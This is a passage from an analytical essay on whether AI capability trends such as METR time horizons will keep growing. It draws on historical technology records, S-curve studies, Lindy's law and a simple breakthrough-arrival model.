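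The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports similar differences between broader categories for August to October, with success rates ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and writing code for running finished models, the average success rate would be 52%. If the share of coding requests rose to 70%, the average would fall to 41% with no change in the agents.

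OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents, which could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and send them more of it, but fall if they come to trust agents and send them harder work. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the second effect is at least plausible.

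OpenAI's working conditions were also unusual between June and October. On 20 July the company shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with tight restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows. This may have made some tasks harder for agents for reasons unrelated to their ability. Naam's finding is good evidence that agents did not become much more dependable on short requests in that period, but the rise at two to eight hours is hard to reconcile with a general levelling off.

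## How often does a new method arrive before the old one runs out?

Even if time horizons are growing now, they could stall in a few years if current methods stop producing gains before anyone finds new ones. On the component-curve view, long-range forecasts depend on how often new methods arrive and how long the gains from each one last. AI has had only a handful of such methods, so forecasters also look at older technologies and at general arguments about how long trends last.

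### Precedents from other technologies

*Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds only one air speed record between 1903 and 1976 that was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. A British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set it in 1956 and was 19 years ahead. The first jets produced no such jump. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before 1956 and 129 mph a year after. The 1976 record still stands. The record therefore rose fastest in the twenty years before it stopped rising, so the rate of growth did not indicate how long the growth would last.

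This case belongs to a wider survey, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years early it came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

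The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, but often the earlier trend was too unclear to say what progress to expect. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century against a clear trend. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps.

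These results seem to favour smooth progress, but ten years is a long time in a trend as fast as AI's. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by more than 100,000. Epoch AI found a step when reasoning models appeared, but it was equal to about nine months of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it.

The AI Impacts survey is more useful on changes in the rate of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, observes that a new technology may change the rate of progress more than it causes a jump. One of her examples is superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, unexpectedly, superconducted at around that temperature, and within two years related materials had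 raised the record to about 125 kelvin. The table gives four changes of rate from the survey.

| Trend | What changed | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Warmest superconductor | Copper-based ceramics | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Air speed record | Fairey Delta 2 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
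| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |

Epoch AI's trend lines rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The ratio of 2.3 is close to the effect of printing. But a new rate can be short-lived. According to Grace, Egyptian pyramid builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

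Steady progress can also produce a jump if a new method has to pass a threshold before it can affect the record. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Grace thinks people tracking rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missiles flew. The next important AI method may likewise already exist but perform worse than current models, and a forecaster who watches only the best models would not predict the jump.

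In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) directly tested S-curves against irregular steps. They used a method that Sood and Tellis had used in 2005 to collect data on 25 technologies in six markets, from lighting to car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, for a total of 804 observations. They then used the earlier years to forecast the last five.

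Their own model assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then rises in a step, and that the size of the steps and the length of the waits vary by technology. Using past performance alone, it had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. A forecast of no improvement had a median error of 0.24, lower than the exponential and all three S-curves they tried. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the step model's error to 0.13. However, it was the most accurate for only ten of the 25 technologies.

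These results count against the idea that every technology follows a neat S-curve, but some of the steps come from the way Sood and colleagues measured progress. The best product on sale cannot improve between releases, even if engineers are making steady gains in the laboratory. METR's frontier also rises only when somebody releases a better model.

The estimated average wait between steps ranged from 15 months for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps, with a median of 4.5 years. These are waits for any improvement within one technology, however small, so they don't show how long a successor takes to arrive. Newer technologies had larger steps and shorter waits, which suggests that AI should improve faster than lamps did. But waits were longer where more technologies competed in the same market. Sood and colleagues suggest that competing technologies split the available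 money and researchers, so many rival approaches to AI might not bring the next breakthrough sooner.

### Does anything keep breakthroughs on schedule?

Critics of the component-curve view point out that it predicts a series of S-curves but not how long the flat stretches between them will last. Progress would follow a smooth exponential only if each new method arrived at just the right time, which nothing guarantees. They also cite the "AI winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when interest and funding fell sharply.

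One reply is that the winters don't appear in measures of what AI could do. Chess programs kept getting stronger through the second winter, with no obvious break. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Jin and colleagues do describe AI's history as three peaks and two troughs, but they count AI systems. That count can lag when money runs short, even if the best systems keep improving.

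The chess evidence is fairly limited. The series starts too late to cover the first AI winter, and AI Impacts was looking for jumps, not pauses. Chess programs also benefited from faster processors whether or not anyone invented a better way to play. Today's AI companies benefit from better chips too, but they need enormous investment to train each new generation of models, so it would probably affect them more directly if investors lost interest.

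A better reply is that people who name the causes of a trend tend to underestimate how long it will last, because they can see the limits of current methods but not the methods that will replace them. The incentives that produced the old methods will also lead researchers to look for new ones. If progress stalled, AI companies would have good reason to move staff and computing power from improving current methods to finding different ones, and a new method would then arrive sooner than the past rate suggests.

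Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives three examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off too early. A series of official forecasts predicted that the growth of solar power would slow almost at once, but it continued at the same rate. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they then kept falling. The third example is the early-2026 forecast of a plateau in METR's data.

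The trend continued in all of these cases, but it is just as easy to find cases where it didn't. Anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next decade. Jin and colleagues list predictions that machines would surpass people, including one from 1965 for the twentieth century and another for 2021. Judging how well extrapolation works would require a sample of trends chosen before their outcomes were known. AI Impacts' survey is the closest example here, but it covers sudden rises and not how often growth stopped.

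### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander also proposes a rule he calls Lindy's law, which is that we should expect a trend whose causes nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He compares this to finding a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

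He dates the current AI trend to 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old and should last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. That figure follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A trend that ends within two years will have lasted nine years at most, which would put the present in the last two-ninths of its life, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%.

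The general formula comes from the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values:

chance of ending within s years = 1 − (t/(t + s))^α

Here t is the age of the trend, and α sets how quickly the chance of a long life falls. Alexander's 22% corresponds to α = 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. He also writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average". If he meant the mean, α would be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would rise to 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

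The starting date matters as much as the formula. If the trend began in 2017, the chance of its ending within two years is 18%. But growth sped up in 2024, and Alexander's rule for a mysterious trend counts from the last time it changed shape. That makes the trend only two years old in 2026 and raises the chance to 50%. The 50% covers any change in the trend, including another acceleration, and not just a plateau.

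The rule would have done badly on the air speed record. In 1976, when the record had been rising for 73 years, the formula with α = 1 would have given a 3% chance that the rise would stop within two years, or 9% counting from the change of rate in 1956. The rise stopped at once. One case doesn't refute the rule, since any trend looks durable just before it ends, but someone who understood the engines and the cost of replacing them could have made a better forecast.

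Alexander accepts that knowledge of the causes should replace the rule where it exists. His main point is that people who say AI will level off before some worrying point should either model what drives progress or explain why the trend should end sooner than its age suggests. That is reasonable, but forecasters know a good deal about the cost of chips and data centres, so those who expect growth to continue can't treat AI as a complete mystery either.

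### A simple model of arrivals

The component-curve view allows a different calculation. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, once every two years on average, and that each gives three years of growth. Growth stops if more than three years pass without a new one. When arrivals are independent and their rate is constant, the chance that a gap exceeds d years is

e^(−d/g)

where g is the average gap. With d = 3 and g = 2, this is e^(−1.5), or 22%. It matches Alexander's figure only by coincidence, because it is the chance that any one gap is too long, not the chance of a stall within two years.

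Growth stops after more than a fifth of breakthroughs, even though the average gap between them is shorter than the time each one sustains growth. A run of growth, counted from the breakthrough that starts it, lasts g(e^(d/g) − 1) years on average. The table compares three arrival rates, with each breakthrough still giving three years of growth.

| Average gap between breakthroughs | Chance that a gap exceeds 3 years | Average run of growth | Average pause |
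|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 19 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 22% | 7 years | 2 years |
| 4 years | 47% | 4.5 years | 4 years |

Seven years of unbroken growth since 2019 is therefore what we would expect from the middle row, but it is also unsurprising under the other two rows.

The history of AI is too short to estimate the gap between breakthroughs much better. Suppose someone counts three major breakthroughs in the seven years since 2019. If they arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about ten months to eleven years, so the chance that a given gap exceeds three years could be anything from 2% to 77%. The count is also uncertain, because people disagree about what qualifies and companies don't always disclose their methods.

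This model and the duration argument can give very different estimates. Suppose the last breakthrough was the reasoning models of September 2024. In September 2026 they would have had one year of growth left, and the chance of no new breakthrough in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The duration argument gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Under that argument, a trend that has lasted longer is less likely to end soon, whereas in the arrival model only the time since the last breakthrough matters. If a later advance counts as a breakthrough, such as whatever lay behind Claude Mythos Preview or the use of AI in research, the 61% falls sharply.

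The assumption that breakthroughs are independent is probably wrong, but it isn't clear whether long gaps are more or less common than the formula implies. A stall would encourage companies to look for new methods, which would make long gaps rarer. But a long stall could also drive investors away, which would prolong the stall. The model also assumes that growth stops abruptly, while overlapping S-curves would slow it gradually.

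In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster, suggested a "maybe like 8%" chance per year of a larger breakthrough, one that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, once companies had scaled it up and refined it. His examples were models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and models that keep learning while in use. A steady 8% a year implies one such breakthrough about every twelve years on average and a 34% chance of at least one in five years.

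His estimate is compatible with a breakthrough of some kind every two years if about one in six is that important. He presented it as a guess, and no result so far could have tested it, because it implies a 92% chance that any given year will pass without such a breakthrough.

### Forecasts that name a limit

A forecast is easier to test if it says what will run out and when. Several forecasters expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' training computation. Until then, companies could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total training computation.

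Suppose, as an invented example, that reinforcement learning starts with 2% of a company's training computation. If the total grows fourfold each year and the computation for reinforcement learning grows twentyfold, reinforcement learning's share rises to 10% after one year and 50% after two. After that, its computation can grow little faster than the total, so its growth slows from more than four doublings a year to about two. If reinforcement learning was the main cause of longer time horizons, they would then grow about half as fast.

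A forecaster who made this argument in the summer of 2025 thought some companies had almost reached that point. If the acceleration ended soon, he expected it to have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would have been about eight hours in April 2026, but METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours. Growth evidently did not return to the old rate in 2025, though he had said only that it might.

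The commentator who called the speed-up temporary in early 2026 gave clearer dates. He expected growth to begin slowing that year and to return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, though he also allowed for a further acceleration. His forecast for 2026 looks wrong so far, and the one for 2027 is still open. METR's November update reportedly found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers, and the ECI shows no clear slowdown. The best evidence for a slowdown is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, but that covers one company over a few months.

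It is also unclear how much a missed prediction would count against the theory. Reinforcement learning may have taken longer to reach a large share of computation than outsiders thought, so the theory could be right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. Or it may have reached that share on time, while another method or AI-assisted research kept progress from slowing. Companies rarely publish how they divide their training computation, so outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

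The forecaster from 2025 also described a limit on total computation. He expected computation to keep growing at the recent pace until 2026, as companies finished data centres that use about one gigawatt of power, and he expected the effects to show in new models through 2027. The next sites, at five gigawatts, would cost about $200 billion each. He doubted that a single company would have one by 2028, and thought that AI might reach the level the older trend implies for 2030 up to two years late. This forecast is about what companies build rather than what researchers discover, so construction plans should provide the first evidence, well before any models trained at those sites appear.
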